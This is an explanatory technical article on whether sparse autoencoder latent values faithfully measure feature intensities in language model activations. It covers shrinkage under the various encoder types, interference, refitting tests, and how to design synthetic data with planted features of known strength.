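# Testing whether sparse autoencoder latent values recover known feature intensities

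## What a latent value is supposed to measure

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a combination of learned components called latents, most of which are inactive on any given input. Researchers name latents after the inputs that activate them ("the Golden Gate Bridge latent", for example), and they often read a latent's value as the strength of the concept, so that a value of 6 means the bridge is more strongly present than a value of 3 does. This reading is an assumption, and testing it requires an independent record of how strongly the concept was present.

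### Activations as sums of features

As a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector. Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes that this vector is a sum:

x = b + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector and b is a constant offset. Each d is a unit vector that stands for a feature, a property the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The number g multiplying d is the feature's intensity on this input, and is zero when the feature is absent.

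Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, called a representation linear when it has this form. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah distinguished two properties within the definition: features combine by addition, and changing a feature's intensity moves the activation along a fixed ray. The second property allows a single number to record how strongly a feature is present, which would be impossible if a more intense version of a concept pointed in a new direction. Olah also considered a third property, that a linear function can retrieve the intensity up to some noise, but was not sure that it belonged in the definition.

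The sum is a hypothesis, and it fails in some cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats it as a useful approximation and lists counterexamples, including features that spread across several interacting subspaces.

If a network had at least as many dimensions as features, it could place all the feature directions at right angles. Subtracting b and taking the dot product of the result with a feature's direction would then give its intensity, g. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent far more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. To see how this affects intensities, suppose a network has three features in two dimensions, with b at zero and directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, 0.87). Neighbouring directions are 60 degrees apart, and the dot product of A and B is 0.5.

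| Features present | Activation | Dot product with A | with B | with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| A at 2 and B at 1 | (2.5, 0.87) | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A at 1 and C at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, B is absent but its reading is still 1, a false signal called interference. In the second row, both features are present and both readings are too high. A negative bias could remove the false reading of B, but the same bias on A would lower a correct reading. The last two rows are a harder case because their activations are identical, so no method can tell from the vector alone whether it contains B or a mixture of A and C. A method can choose between these explanations by preferring the one with fewer features, which will usually be right if features are rare and seldom occur together.

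Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the overlaps between features are probably much smaller. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, so a feature at intensity 2 adds about 0.3 to that neighbour's reading. Around 34 features are active at once, so small errors can add up.

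### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the sum from activations alone. In its usual form it consists of two steps:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each latent has its own row of W_enc; the encoder takes the dot product of that row with the centred activation, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most results to zero. What remains is the latent value, f. The second line is the decoder. Each latent also has a column of W_dec, its decoder direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent value, plus an offset. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

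L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S is a penalty on activations that use too many latents, and λ sets its weight. Some versions drop the penalty and enforce sparsity through σ instead.

The decoder equation has the same form as the sum of features, with f in place of g, which is why people tend to read latent values as intensities. But the loss doesn't include the true intensities. Training rewards a good reconstruction from few latents, and f matches g only as far as that goal requires. The encoder is also deliberately simple. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Monosemanticity* that finding the sparsest exact solution for each input is computationally intractable in general. They preferred a single quick encoder pass partly because a stronger search might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

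The main versions differ in how they keep most latents at zero:

- L1 autoencoders, the kind Bricken and colleagues trained, use a σ that replaces negative numbers with zero (a ReLU) and penalise the sum of the latent values. The penalty falls on large values as well as on numerous ones, which causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimation of intensities.
- Gated autoencoders, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, decide in one computation which latents are on and set their values in another. The sparsity penalty applies only to the on-off decision.
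- TopK autoencoders keep the k largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained them at OpenAI with no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so that some inputs can use more latents than others. After training, a single global threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.
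- JumpReLU autoencoders, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it pass unchanged, while the penalty counts active latents and ignores their size.

### Intensity has no natural unit

A latent affects the reconstruction only through the product of its value and its decoder direction, so doubling the length of the decoder direction and halving the latent value leaves x̂ unchanged. In an L1 autoencoder, halving the latent's encoder row and bias halves its value. A JumpReLU autoencoder would also need its threshold halved. In a TopK autoencoder, the rescaling has to come after the selection, because the selection compares latents with one another. If the lengths of the decoder directions were unconstrained, L1 training would shrink every latent value to reduce the penalty and lengthen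 the decoder directions to compensate.

Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every decoder direction at length one. The April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead lets the lengths vary and multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction. The number to read is then f‖w‖, the latent value times that length. After training, the team folds the lengths into the encoder, which gives decoder directions of length one without changing the autoencoder's outputs. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) follows the same rule.

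The correction can be large. A latent with value 4 and a decoder direction of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction, as does a latent with value 1 and a direction of length 2. Comparing only the raw values would make the first feature seem four times as strong. The true intensities must also account for the length of the feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give their synthetic features directions of length one, so an intensity of 5 means a contribution of length 5.

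Rescaling the inputs can also change the ratios between feature intensities. Anthropic's recipes multiply the whole dataset by one constant, which preserves these ratios, but Gao and colleagues scale each activation separately to length one. Suppose a feature has intensity 3 in two activations, one of length 10 and one of length 30. After Gao and colleagues' scaling, its intensities are 0.3 and 0.1, so the values of a latent that tracked them perfectly would differ threefold even though the original intensities were equal.

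### Four claims about a latent value

"The latent measures the concept" can mean any of several claims. For each one, the invented values below show what a latent could output at true intensities of 0, 1, 2 and 4 if that claim held and no stronger one did.

| Claim | Values at 0, 1, 2, 4 | What the claim supports |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fires when the feature is present | 0, 3, 1, 2 | Yes-or-no monitoring |
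| Its value rises with intensity (it is monotone) | 0, 1, 1.4, 2 | Ranking examples; alarms above a chosen level |
| Its value is a straight line in intensity wherever the feature is present | 0, 1, 1.5, 2.5 | Comparing differences in strength across inputs that contain the feature |
| Its value equals the intensity | 0, 1, 2, 4 | Steering to a chosen intensity; comparing different latents |

Much of the literature makes only the weakest claim, that a latent's value indicates whether a concept is present. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise score each latent as a yes-or-no classifier, counting any value above zero as a detection. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explicitly separate this claim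 from the others in their Gated design, where they describe detecting active features and estimating their magnitudes as separate tasks for the encoder.

Researchers usually name a latent by ranking inputs by its value and looking at the highest ones. This relies on the second claim, that high values go with strong presence. It does not establish the first claim, because a latent's high values can be reliable even when its low values are mostly noise. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, described a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time this latent fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

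Monitoring can rely on either of the first two claims. If an alarm sounds whenever the latent is nonzero, the latent only has to fire reliably. If the alarm should ignore passing mentions and catch strong cases, the operator has to set a threshold above zero, and that threshold corresponds to a level of intensity only if the latent's value rises with intensity.

Comparing amounts of a feature requires more of the latent value. In the third row of the table, the value is zero when the feature is absent and rises in a straight line with intensity once it is present. Raising the intensity from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the value and raising it from 2 to 4 adds 1, so differences between inputs that contain the feature stay in proportion. Ratios are not preserved, because intensity doubles from 2 to 4 while the value rises only from 1.5 to 2.5. To show that one text is twice as angry as another, the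 value would also have to reach zero when the line is extended down to zero intensity. Here it reaches 0.5. Averages over many documents can also mislead if the response is curved, since a set with a few intense passages and a set with many mild ones can have the same average intensity but different average latent values.

Steering means changing a latent's value and passing the change on to the rest of the model. Anthropic's April 2024 experiments multiplied latent values by zero or by two. Suppose the decoder direction is right but the latent's value is only half the feature's true intensity. If the experimenter adds the change in the latent's contribution to the original activation, setting the value to zero removes only half of the feature, and doubling the value raises the intensity by 50 percent instead of 100. With this method, the intervention removes or doubles the feature only if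 the latent's value equals the true intensity. Many people who steer models avoid the issue by trying strengths until one works, which requires a good direction but not an accurate intensity. That search can be awkward. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that the range of usable strengths is narrow, around half the typical size of a layer's activation, and that one coefficient that suits all prompts is hard to find.

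The choice of scale affects only the fourth claim. A latent whose decoder direction has the wrong length can still fire on the right inputs, rank them correctly and increase linearly with intensity. Interference can cause errors in any use that depends on a single input. In the two-dimensional example, feature A at intensity 2 was measured as 2 on its own and as 2.5 when B was also present. A latent can therefore be monotone on average and still put two particular inputs in the wrong order.

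### Where the true intensities come from

All four claims compare f with g, but in a real language model nobody knows g or even has a list of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this lack of ground truth a key challenge in improving sparse autoencoders, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues gave the same reason for using synthetic data.

One solution is to build the data from known features. The experimenter chooses the feature directions, decides which features occur in each sample and at what intensity, sums the scaled directions, and trains an autoencoder on the resulting vectors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and draws the intensity of each active feature from a log-normal distribution, which produces many moderate values and a tail of high ones. The experimenter then knows every g exactly, but only because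 the intensities are invented. Elhage and colleagues drew theirs uniformly between 0 and 1 and called the choice arbitrary.

The other way is to use a real model and take an attribute from outside it as a stand-in for g. Gao and colleagues collected 61 labelled classification tasks, covering attributes such as sentiment and language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. Their labels are yes or no, so they provide little evidence about the three stronger claims. A stand-in can also be graded. In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic had versions of Claude rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept was to a passage, and their ratings largely agreed. But g describes the activation, so it may not be proportional to these ratings of the text. If the network stored relevance on a compressed scale, with 8 and 10 nearly the same distance along the direction, even a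 latent that recovered g perfectly would have a nonlinear relationship with the ratings.

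## The distortion each kind of encoder should produce

Each method of keeping latents at zero distorts their values in its own way. In simple cases, a short calculation gives the response curve, which is the average latent value at each true intensity. It helps to calculate this curve before running an experiment. If an L1 autoencoder's latent values are all half a unit below the true intensities, its loss function may be the cause, but the same result from a JumpReLU autoencoder would need another explanation.

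### An L1 penalty subtracts a constant

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in their paper on Gated autoencoders, credit Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey (2024) with drawing attention to shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey's derivation uses one feature and one latent. The feature has intensity g, the decoder direction is correct and has length one, and the encoder can output any value a. Their loss divides the squared error by d, the number of dimensions in the activation, and adds c times the latent value:

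(a − g)²/d + c·a

Near a = g, lowering a slightly costs almost no accuracy but still reduces the penalty, so the minimum lies below g. Setting the derivative, 2(a − g)/d + c, to zero gives

a = g − cd/2

If the result is negative, the best available value is zero. The full response curve is therefore max(g − cd/2, 0), which statisticians call soft thresholding. Wright and Sharkey trained with c = 0.002 on activations with 512 dimensions, so their offset is 0.512.

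| True intensity | Predicted latent value | Share of the intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 49% |
| 5 | 4.488 | 90% |

Above the offset, the curve is a straight line with a slope of one, so it preserves differences between intensities but not their ratios. An intensity of 5 gives a latent value about nine times as large as an intensity of 1 does. Below the offset, the latent is zero, so it also fails to detect weak instances of the feature. The feature's frequency has no effect in this calculation, because if the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, p multiplies both terms of the loss and drops out.

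The offset depends on how the loss is written. With the loss from the previous section, ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), it is λ/2. Wright and Sharkey's coefficient of 0.002 corresponds to λ = 1.024, because they divide the squared error by 512. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a loss that uses the length of the error instead of its square, which makes the offset vary between inputs. If the rest of the autoencoder leaves an error of length r at right angles to the feature, and λ is below one, minimising this loss gives an offset of λr/√(1 − λ²), so values shrink more on inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

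Overlap between features also changes the offset. When two latents are active and their decoder directions have cosine similarity ρ, minimising the squared-error loss gives each an offset of λ/(2(1 + ρ)). Wright and Sharkey's offset of 0.512 would fall to 0.445 at a similarity of 0.15 and rise to 0.602 at −0.15. An encoder with one fixed bias per latent can only approximate these values, so some scatter around the predicted curve is normal.

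### Thresholds, gates and ranks

The JumpReLU autoencoder's loss includes a fixed penalty, λ, for each active latent. With a single feature of intensity g, leaving the latent inactive adds g² to the loss through reconstruction error, while outputting the full intensity adds λ. The latent's value should therefore be zero until g exceeds √λ, then jump to the correct value, g.

The separate threshold matters because of interference. The JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues considers a latent whose pre-activation (the number the encoder computes before applying σ) is high when the feature is present, and low but sometimes positive when it is absent. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a bias that removes the false readings also lowers the correct ones, whereas a separate threshold can remove the false readings without this effect.

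An appendix to the Gated paper gives an example in which the pre-activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU that starts at 0 fires on half of the inputs without the feature. One that starts at 1 fires on only about 16 percent of them, but it subtracts 1 from the pre-activation, so 2 becomes 1. Doubling the slope restores the 2, but 1.5 then becomes 1 and 3 becomes 4. A JumpReLU with its threshold at 1 leaves all three values unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer the example as intuition and did not test it. The example suggests that heavy interference could give an L1 autoencoder a slope above one as well as an offset.

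Interference also blurs the jump. Suppose the threshold is 0.512, the true intensity is exactly 0.512, and interference adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The latent fires on half of these inputs, and its average value when it fires is about 0.67. Averaging only the nonzero values therefore overestimates the intensity of weak features, while including the zeros makes the average rise gradually around the threshold instead of jumping as the theory predicts.

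Gated autoencoders should produce nearly the same curve as JumpReLU ones. For each latent, the gate computes a number and turns the latent on if that number is positive. During training, the L1 penalty applies to the gate's numbers, and an auxiliary loss trains those same numbers to reconstruct the activation. For a single feature, this is the same problem an L1 autoencoder solves, so the gate's number settles at g − λ/2, and the latent turns on once g exceeds λ/2. The penalty doesn't apply to the part of the encoder that sets the latent's value, so its best output is g. A Gated autoencoder therefore misses the same weak instances as an L1 autoencoder with the same λ, but gives the others their full value.

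P-annealing, introduced by Karvonen and colleagues, changes the penalty instead of the encoder. The penalty is the sum of the latent values, each raised to a power p that starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 during training. When p is below 1, each further increase in a latent value adds less to the penalty, so strong features shrink less than weak ones. With a squared-error loss and the same λ, the offset at p = 0.2 is a fifth of the L1 offset for a latent value of 1, and about an eighteenth for a value of 5.

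TopK autoencoders have no fixed response curve, because whether a feature's latent activates depends on the other features in the input. Suppose k is 2 and a feature has intensity 1. If the other features present have intensities of 3 and 2, its latent outputs 0. If they have intensities of 3 and 0.5, it outputs 1. If each case occurs half the time, the average output at intensity 1 is 0.5, even though the latent never outputs 0.5. Changing the mix of features in the data would change the curve even if the autoencoder stayed the same. TopK can also activate latents whose features are absent, because when an input contains fewer than k features, latents that pick up only interference can fill the remaining places.

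| Encoder | Intensity 0.5 | Intensity 1 | Intensity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, offset 0.512 | 0 | 0.488 | 4.488 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.512 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Gated, gate opening at 0.512 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| TopK | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 5 |

Gao and colleagues replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold after training, so that each latent's output no longer depended on the other latents. With an ordinary TopK autoencoder, the threshold matched the ranking's reconstruction quality only when it kept fewer latents active than in training. Adding a second loss term that allowed four times as many active latents nearly removed the difference. BatchTopK autoencoders switch to a threshold after training, so their response curves should resemble JumpReLU's.

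None of these encoders outputs negative values. A feature whose intensity can be positive or negative, such as sentiment on a single axis, therefore needs two latents or loses half its range. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explores an encoder that lets one latent represent both signs.

### Noise lowers the slope without a penalty

Most of these calculations assume that the encoder can measure g cleanly. Suppose instead that a latent's input is z = g + n, where n is interference that is independent of g. The encoder has to estimate g by multiplying z by some slope β. If both quantities are measured from their averages, the mean squared error is

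(1 − β)² Var(g) + β² Var(n)

and the slope that minimises it is

β = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(n))

The best slope is the signal variance divided by the total variance, so it is below one whenever there is noise. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the best slope is 0.8. If the average intensity is 2, a feature at intensity 4 will be estimated at 3.6 on average, and a feature at intensity 1 at 1.2.

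An experimenter can distinguish dilution from L1 shrinkage by plotting latent values against true intensities. L1 shrinkage moves the line down and leaves its slope at one, while dilution flattens the line and can raise the low values. Dilution can also affect JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders, because its formula contains no penalty. The formula assumes that other latents reconstruct the interfering features. If they don't, the latent can reduce the reconstruction error by including some of the interference in its value.

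Dilution should be worse for rare features. A feature that is either absent or present at intensity 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is its frequency. With a noise variance of 0.01, the best slope is 0.9 for a feature on 10 percent of inputs and about 0.5 for a feature on 1 percent. These figures overstate the problem for a sparse autoencoder, whose threshold or bias removes much of the noise on inputs without the feature. The direction of the effect agrees with Wright and Sharkey's reasoning that the rarer a feature is, the more likely a given activation of its latent is to come from interference.

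### Shrinkage in trained autoencoders

Wright and Sharkey tested their prediction on Pythia-70m, a small language model with six layers. They trained an L1 autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the output of each layer and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. The average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

They then gave each latent a scaling factor and trained these factors without the sparsity penalty, keeping the encoder and decoder fixed. This reduced the squared error by 6 percent. It also removed 16 percent of the extra perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) that appears when reconstructions replace the model's own activations. Training the decoder along with the factors increased these reductions to 9 and 24 percent. Training the original autoencoder for longer improved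 each measure by less than 1 percent. They kept the encoder fixed because retraining it without the penalty destroyed much of the sparsity.

A single scaling factor cannot correct a constant offset at more than one intensity. In the earlier example, the correct factor is 2.05 for an intensity of 1 and 1.11 for an intensity of 5. Adding 0.512 whenever the latent is active would correct both readings.

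The learned factors also test the formula, which predicts that weaker features need larger factors but that the amount added should be the same for all. As predicted, weaker latents had larger factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of a latent's average strength. The amount added had almost no correlation with strength (−0.08), although the correlation rose to 0.38 when Wright and Sharkey controlled for frequency.

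Latents that fired more often received larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79, or 0.65 after controlling for strength, although the one-feature formula predicts that frequency should not matter. Regression dilution does not explain this, because it affects rare features most. A diluted slope is also already the best one for a noisy input, so training the factors would not raise it. The formula therefore describes reasonably well how shrinkage varies with intensity within an autoencoder, but it does not reliably predict which latents shrink most.

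The length ratio is a flawed measure of shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, any imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than its input, even if it is unbiased. An unbiased autoencoder that missed a quarter of the squared length would have a ratio of about 0.87, which is within Wright and Sharkey's range. Shrinkage was certainly part of the reason their ratios fell below 1, since training the factors and the decoder raised the ratio in layer 3 from 0.84 to 0.93, but we can't tell how much from the ratio alone.

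Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a different measure, γ. They find the number by which to divide every reconstruction so as to minimise the squared error, which works out as

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over inputs. A value of 1 means no overall bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Google language model, their L1 autoencoders had a γ of 0.77 with about 10 active latents per input and 0.87 with about 46. Gated autoencoders at the same layer stayed between 0.997 and 1.016 with up to 123 active latents. Some training runs gave odd results, including a Gated autoencoder at layer 6 with a γ of 2.56, so a single value needs checking against similar runs.

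The size of the bias also varies between models. Karvonen and colleagues found a γ of around 0.98 for autoencoders on their chess model and around 0.80 on their Othello model, although the two models have the same architecture. Gated autoencoders and p-annealing both brought γ closer to 1.

Strong features dominate γ, so it is a limited guide to individual latents. Suppose two features occur equally often but never together, one at intensity 1 and the other at intensity 5. With an offset of 0.512, the formula gives a γ of 0.89. That suggests an 11 percent loss, but the weaker feature has lost more than half its intensity.

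Correcting the latent values does not undo all of the L1 penalty's effects. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained L1 autoencoder's directions and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality between L1 and Gated autoencoders. They concluded that Gated training also finds better encoder and decoder directions.

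### Refitting the active latents

γ compares whole reconstructions. Gao and colleagues used a more direct test that gives a corrected value for every active latent:

1. Run the encoder on an activation and record the support, the set of latents that are active.
2. Freeze the decoder and keep all other latents at zero.
3. Find the non-negative values for the active latents that minimise the squared reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty.
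4. Compare the new values with the encoder's.

Step 3 finds the u ≥ 0 that minimises ‖D_S u − (x − b_dec)‖², where D_S contains the decoder directions of the active latents. Gao and colleagues solved this by gradient descent. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) applies the same refit to autoencoders on larger language models, using a standard non-negative least squares solver and checking each solution numerically. These checks are useful because an unfinished optimisation would leave errors that look like the encoder's.

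If shrinkage is present, refitting should raise the values on average. In the one-feature example, it would raise 0.488 to 1 and 4.488 to 5. At intensity 0.5 the latent is inactive, and refitting would leave it inactive. The average change therefore leaves out the weak instances that the penalty has removed. Refitting also measures only part of the amortisation gap, the accuracy lost by using a single encoder pass, because it keeps the set of latents that the encoder selected.

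As expected, Gao and colleagues found that refitting tended to increase the values in L1 autoencoders, while the changes in TopK autoencoders were smaller and had no consistent direction. Refitting noticeably improved reconstruction in both. The L1 autoencoders still performed worse than the TopK ones afterward, so shrinkage explained only part of their disadvantage.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represents 22 of the features and drops the other ten. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations, chose one L1 and one TopK autoencoder, each with about four active latents per input, and refitted both on 5,000 new activations.

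| Autoencoder | Active latents per input | Change in mean active value | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

As expected from the theory, the L1 values were too low, and raising them removed most of the error. The TopK result is more surprising because refitting hardly changed the average value but removed almost two-thirds of the squared error. Many individual values must therefore have been wrong in ways that cancelled out in the average. For example, if two latents with perpendicular directions should have values of 2 and 1 but instead have 2.2 and 0.8, both values are wrong but their average is still 1.5.

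Removing the penalty therefore fixes a systematic bias but doesn't make each latent value accurate. With Bal's TopK autoencoder, an average over thousands of documents might be reliable even if a comparison between two particular inputs is not. The percentages measure how much of the existing error disappeared, not how large the errors were relative to the intensities. To measure that, an experimenter has to compare latent values directly with the true intensities.

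### Why refitted values may still be wrong

Refitting finds the best values for the given decoder directions and support. If the directions and support are correct, the active directions are linearly independent, and there is no other error, the refitted values equal the true intensities, apart from any difference in units. In the two-dimensional example, dot products gave readings of 2.5 and 2 for features A and B. If the latents for both features are active, refitting recovers the true intensities, 2 and 1.

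If only A's latent is active, the refitted value is 2.5, because the solver lowers the error by using A's direction to reconstruct as much of B as it can. A wrong decoder direction also distorts the value. When the learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one and no other latent is active, the best value is 0.9 times the true intensity.

Bal's toy data almost certainly contain errors of this sort. Each feature is present on 5 percent of inputs, so an average input contains about 1.1 of the 22 represented features, but the autoencoders used about four latents per input. Most of the active latents therefore could not have represented a separate feature that was present, but refitting still assigned them values. Bal also found latents that matched a feature's direction but never fired for it, and refitting leaves those at zero.

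Reconstruction error can't detect the problem, because a wrong set of latents can fit perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a case for the first principal component in GPT-2, the direction along which activations vary most. An autoencoder can reconstruct this component with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel in other directions. Suppose the component is (2, 0). A latent with direction (1, 0) and value 2 reproduces it exactly. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 1.67. Refitting would change nothing in either case, but only the single latent's value equals the intensity.

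An L1 penalty favours the first solution, because its latent values add up to 2, compared with 3.33 in the second. TopK training favours neither. When the same study added a penalty on latent values to TopK training, the share of partly aligned latents among the top 50 fell from 93.6 to 73 percent. The penalty that makes values too low can therefore also favour decoder directions for which the values are meaningful. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tries to keep this benefit without the shrinkage. During training, a solver with an L1 penalty selects the active latents, and a second solver without the penalty refits their values before the decoder is updated.

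## Generating data with planted features of known intensity

According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), directly testing whether an autoencoder recovers features requires knowing both the directions that generated the data and each feature's value on each sample. An autoencoder that matches the directions may still get the values wrong, so the data must allow each to be tested separately.

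### From directions to activations

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a direction for each feature by sampling every coordinate from a standard normal distribution, then divide the direction by its length so that its new length is one.
2. For each sample, decide which features fire.
3. Draw an intensity for each feature that fires, and give every other feature an intensity of zero.
4. Multiply each direction by its intensity and add up the results.
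5. Save the directions and the full list of intensities for every sample, including the zeros.

Small variations in these steps can change what the saved intensities mean. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) left out the division in step 1. Its 512 directions in 256 dimensions therefore have lengths of about 16, and a coefficient of 0.5 adds a vector of length 8. This did not affect the paper's comparison of directions, but it would affect a test of intensity. An autoencoder with decoder directions of length one should give a latent value of 8, so the experimenter would have to multiply each saved coefficient by the length of its direction.

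Interference depends largely on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√D, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.04 in 768. If k other features are active with an average squared intensity of m, the interference in the dot product with one feature's direction has a variance of roughly km/D. Adding features to the dictionary matters much less if the number active at once stays the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features.

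In step 2, some experimenters fix the number of active features per sample. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses exactly three active features out of 16, and *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses exactly five out of 100. A fixed number makes the task easier for a TopK autoencoder, because k can equal the number of active features in every sample. If 200 features fire independently, each on 2.5 percent of samples, the average number active is still five, but roughly one sample in eight has eight or more. A TopK autoencoder with k set to 5 must leave out some of the active features in those samples.

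It also helps to choose a feature's frequency and average intensity separately. In one variant of their data, O'Neill and colleagues made the more frequent features stronger. If latents for rare features have inaccurate values on such data, an experimenter cannot tell whether rarity or weakness is responsible.

Any transformation after step 4 also changes the true intensities. Rescaling the axes, for example, changes the lengths of the feature directions, so the original intensities no longer describe the data the autoencoder receives. Rescaling can also make the directions harder to recover. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) summed two of 16 directions in eight dimensions and then rescaled the axes by factors between 1 and 1/100. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions fell from 0.91 to 0.51, although the rescaling was reversible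 and so lost no information.

### Fixed directions or a trained bottleneck

Instead of choosing the directions, one can let a small network learn them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of feature values, x, into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and to reconstruct x from h. The vector h serves as the activation, and each column of W is a feature's direction.

These columns do not all have length one. A column's length shows how fully the network represents the feature, and is close to zero for a feature that the network drops. The intensity in the activation is therefore the planted value multiplied by the column's length:

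gᵢ = xᵢ‖Wᵢ‖

If the planted value is 0.8 and the column has length 0.5, the true intensity is 0.4. An experimenter who compared the latent value with 0.8 would see only half the intensity they expected and might blame shrinkage, even if the autoencoder had made no error.

The overlaps between features in a bottleneck come from training, as they do in a real network, but some of the arrangements it learns make intensities impossible to recover. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of features with exactly opposite directions. If two such features have intensities of 0.8 and 0.5, they add up to a vector of length 0.3, identical to the first feature alone at 0.3. Fixed random directions are therefore a better starting point for testing intensity. A bottleneck can then show whether the result holds for learned directions.

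### Why the spread of intensities matters most

The distribution in step 3 determines whether the data can test intensity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives every feature it selects for a sample the same weight, so a latent that only detected the feature would appear to measure its intensity perfectly. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead adds an exponentially distributed amount to a fixed minimum, which can produce a very wide spread of intensities.

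A useful summary is r, the standard deviation of the nonzero intensities divided by their mean. Suppose a latent detects a rare feature without error but outputs the same number every time. Across all inputs, the correlation between its value and the true intensity is approximately

1/√(1 + r²)

The last column of the table gives this correlation for each distribution. A latent's correlation has to be higher than this to show that its value contains information beyond the feature's presence or absence.

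| Source | Nonzero intensities | r | Correlation for an on-off latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | All equal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Rectified Gaussian, means from 5 to 4, standard deviations near 0.5 | About 0.13 | 0.99 |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Log-normal (0, 0.25) | 0.25 or 0.53 | 0.97 or 0.88 |
| Xiao and Wilson | Uniform from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
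| Simon and colleagues | Half-normal plus 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Elhage and colleagues; Marks and colleagues | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Signed standard normal | Undefined; 0.76 for absolute values | 0.80 for absolute values |
| *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* | Minimum plus exponential | Between 0 and 1, depending on the minimum | 0.71 to 1.00 |

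The log-normal row has two values because 0.25 could be either the standard deviation or the variance of the logarithm.

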